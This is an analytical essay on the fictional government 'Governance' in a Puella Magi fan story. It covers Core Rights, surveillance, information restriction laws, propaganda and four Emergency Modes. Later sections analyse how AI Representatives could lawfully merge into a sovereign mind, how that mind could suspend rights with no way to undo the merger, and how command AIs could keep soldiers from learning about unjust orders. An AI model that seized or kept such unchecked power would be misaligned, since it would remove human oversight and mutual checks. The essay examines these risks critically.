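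Respect for AIs supports both kinds of claim. Governance counts the welfare of sentient AIs and gives them seats, so they are not subjects of a purely human government. But their approval is hard to interpret, because whoever designs an AI's values could design it to approve of the government. Its consent would then be weak evidence that the government deserved it.

Core Rights provide the best procedural basis for the government's right to rule, because they limit what officials may do even for a good result. The story never lists these rights. alicemaz counts among them freedom of religion and the right to leave semi-independent colonies, abusive families and abusive organisations. TV Tropes mentions a colony whose rulers used mind-control devices on its people, and Governance intervened because this violated Core Rights.

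Freedom of religion also has a practical benefit. Kyouko's Cult of Hope, which has its own money and followers, gathered the evidence of grief cube shortages in a supply system the government partly runs. A government that allowed no independent religion would not have faced that scrutiny. The right to leave is weaker than it sounds, since someone who escapes a bad colony still lives under Governance.

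### Surveillance and restricted information

Citizens could hardly remove Governance by force. Hundreds of military stations orbit Earth to stop an alien invasion, which is a good reason to have them, but they could also be used against a rebellion. According to the first chapter, each could almost certainly wipe out continents.

Governance prefers dense cities partly because they are easier to watch. The narrator calls this one of many "practical compromises to theoretical eudaimonia". Drones patrol the skies, and Mami has to jump out of a transport tube to visit Kyouko without leaving a record. The surveillance does some good, since the sentries apparently catch ordinary people who fall. But the system also deletes magical girls' movements from its daily records, because people who worked out where demons appear might panic or come to watch. In chapter 12, a cloaked drone the size of a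 fly clings to Ryouko's hair. She doesn't know it is there, and the narration doesn't yet reveal who sent it.

The Information Restriction Acts do more to weaken the government's procedural claim. They hide what happens to girls who accept an Incubator's offer, including the removal of their souls, the link between despair and the corruption of their gems, and the number who die in their first combat assignment. Teachers who reveal more than the curriculum allows lose their jobs and may face punishment. The law also forbids parents to discourage their daughters from accepting, although according to TV Tropes this rule is almost never enforced.

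A girl who accepts owes the military thirty years of service, starting at once, and can enter combat at thirteen. The Incubator tells Ryouko that she will get only one chance and that talking to her family would probably spoil her wish. The defence is that humanity might lose the war without magical girls. The Acts are also impossible to enforce, and Ryouko has already found most of the forbidden facts online. Her choice is therefore fairly informed, but a girl who trusted her teachers would know much less about what she was agreeing to.

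### Propaganda and secret exceptions

Schools teach that humanity has reached the end of history. This also helps Governance, because people who believe it have little reason to imagine a different government. Ryouko, at least, is unconvinced by the lesson. TV Tropes notes that people call their own period "The Future", a habit Governance seems to encourage.

The Lei Fang documentary is harder to excuse, because it misrepresented an evacuation to win support for a larger fleet. The larger fleet presumably helped when the aliens arrived, but Governance hadn't known they were coming. Governance was more honest about X-25, a rogue colony where a cult had tried to mass-produce magical girls. According to TV Tropes, it told the public most of the truth because a cover-up was nearly impossible and the facts made the government look good. Those reasons wouldn't stop Governance from telling a lie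 that was easy to keep up.

Governance also makes secret exceptions to its own rules. It breaks its limits on body modification to fight the war, and the spare bodies it grows for magical girls are technically illegal. It organises its most secret research so that neither the police nor the researchers know who will benefit. A war for survival could justify all of this, but citizens who don't know about an exception cannot judge whether it is necessary. They still live with the official limits. Ryouko's implants could give her virtual reality and direct mental communication, but Governance restricts both because it considers unlimited use inhuman.

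Most people on Earth seem happy in spite of all this. Ryouko's parents and classmates enjoy their hobbies and their long lives. But Ryouko feels useless, and Simona complains that Earth has the same people, cities and ideas everywhere. Governance makes space travel far too expensive for most civilians, so the usual way to leave is to join the military after turning a hundred. Ryouko's mother says most who go do not survive. TV Tropes contributors think the story strongly implies that Governance set the prices to push restless centenarians into enlisting. Whether or not Governance intended it, the arrangement removes many of the people most likely to complain, so the calm on Earth is poor evidence that everyone is content.

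### The four Emergency Modes

Governance can suspend many of its own limits in a crisis. A passage from Hieronym's text, reproduced by alicemaz, describes four levels, each more efficient than the last but more damaging to civil liberties and Governance ideology.

| Level | Who can invoke it | What changes | Core Rights | Used? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Not specified | All Representatives meet in a full Emergency Session and give the problem at least some of their computing time | In force | Yes |
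| Two | A majority of the Level One session | The Directorate merges into one sovereign mind, called Governance, which contains every Representative, every advisory AI and most military AIs | No suspension mentioned | No |
| Three | The merged mind | Every citizen joins the military and receives orders through a two-way link to the brain; the merged mind becomes "Humanity" | Suspended | No |
| Four | 90 percent of human citizens and AIs, voting directly | Civilian Emergency Safety Packages stay on permanently, and machines in effect manage all human interaction | No restoration mentioned | No |

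Representatives last used Level One after the aliens attacked Aurora Colony and ended it three weeks after the battle of New Athens. People expect Level Two only if an invasion of Earth is imminent, Level Three if Earth is about to fall, and Level Four if human civilisation is about to be destroyed.

Citizens vote only on Level Four. The steps that create a single ruler and then suspend Core Rights need no public vote. The TV Tropes description of the modes as something a majority vote of humanity can activate makes them sound much more democratic than they are.

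Just over 53 percent of Representatives are AIs, so if each Representative has one vote, the AIs could invoke Level Two even if every human member objected. The merged mind could then invoke Level Three by itself. Whoever compromised the framework behind nearly all AIs might be able to take both steps lawfully.

At Levels Three and Four, the link to the brain does not force anyone to obey orders. But at Level Three the government regains the power to execute people and imprison them summarily, so refusing an order could be very dangerous. At Level Four, the safety packages that left Ryouko unsure whether her courage was her own would never switch off. A whole population in that state might obey freely, as far as anyone could tell, and still not be making its own decisions.

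The 90 percent threshold is a safeguard, although it is unclear whether humans and AIs must each reach it. If Governance counted them together, a group that made up less than a tenth of voters could be outvoted even if all its members voted no. The vote might also come after Level Three, when the voters would already be soldiers without Core Rights.

Level Two would create the AI technocracy that the founders rejected. In the story, philosophers debate whether the merged mind would be more like a "Supreme Dictator" or a "Philosopher-King". The founders must have thought that debate, recorded meetings and separate advocates were worth keeping only while humanity had time for them. The text describes no procedure for separating the merged mind again, so the mind would apparently have to decide for itself that the emergency was over.

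Letting an AI complete a task, such as planning production, is different from letting it govern. Level Two is clearly a case of letting an AI govern. The allocation cut in Hieronym's first chapter is harder to classify, because a committee approved it but took the whole plan from an AI.

### Who can hold a sovereign to its limits

alicemaz thinks that every government has to balance the power to act against limits on that power. Too few limits allow abuse, but too many can be dangerous as well. The essay's examples come from the United States, where the filibuster and other obstacles made it hard for Congress to act. Presidents and agencies then found ways around Congress, and the country ended up with less scrutiny than if the legislature had worked normally.

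The essay therefore separates limits that must never change from those that can be revised. Core Rights express human dignity, which alicemaz says people can only take on faith. Governance ideology consists of rules that are useful in particular circumstances, such as the bans on extreme body modification. Politicians often blur the two, giving practical rules undeserved moral weight. Even voting is revisable, according to alicemaz, because a state could find another way to make its rulers serve the many and protect everyone's rights.

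This makes Governance easier to defend, since its lack of elections no longer disqualifies it. But the essay also names elections by secret ballot as the foremost outside check on the American federal government, and lists such checks among what distinguishes a republic from a dictatorship. Governance recognizes legal rights and has some internal checks, but nothing in the story clearly replaces the ballot. A revisable rule also needs someone entitled to revise it. When officials secretly break the limits on body modification, they deny everyone else a say in whether those limits should change.

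Core Rights have a different weakness, which alicemaz admits has "always bothered" her. Nobody can force a supreme ruler to respect a limit, because any person or body that could would be the true ruler. She takes this point from Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who supported the Nazis and defined the sovereign as whoever can declare a state of exception. She rejects Schmitt's admiration for such power and prefers Cincinnatus, the Roman who gave up his dictatorship once the crisis had passed.

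alicemaz answers that many people can enforce limits on one another without anyone being supreme. A judge may sentence a man to death but cannot shoot him in the street, because other officials would treat it as murder. Leaders of a coup need soldiers, courts and broadcasters to go along with them. In ancient Rome, the common people won concessions from the ruling class by walking out of the city together. She doesn't think such pressure is always good, since a mob can enforce a cruel custom just as effectively.

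This kind of enforcement depends on separate people who can see an abuse, refuse to take part and expect others to join them. Governance has some of these checks in normal times, with thousands of competing interests and AI partners that watch human officials for corruption. But the Representatives who should restrain one another also merge into a single mind, and then none of them can separately resign or call the police. The essay praises merging as a way to avoid deadlock but doesn't consider how it affects mutual enforcement.

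Level Two would remove most of what remains. alicemaz's basic recipe for a coup is to control the military, the judiciary and the media. The merged mind would contain most military AIs and all the advisory AIs, including those that watch officials, and would hold supreme sovereignty by law. It might still contain real disagreement, as an undecided person does. But once it reached a decision, no Representative would remain outside the mind to oppose it.

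alicemaz doesn't rely on mutual enforcement alone. She doubts that anyone can design an incorruptible system, because every privileged class eventually finds ways to pass its privileges on. The powerful families within the MSY, with their reputation for nepotism, fit that pattern well. Her final answer is civic virtue, meaning that a state needs people who care about the common good for its own sake. She quotes the Confucian philosopher Xunzi: "There are men who create order; there are no rules creating order of themselves".

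After a merger, that virtue would have to come either from the merged mind or from the people still outside it. Magical girls would be the strongest of those people, but they need grief cubes to survive, and the government handles part of the supply. Human soldiers could refuse an unjust order, as Xunzi's good men presumably would. But command AIs decide what information each soldier receives, so soldiers might never learn that an order was unjust.
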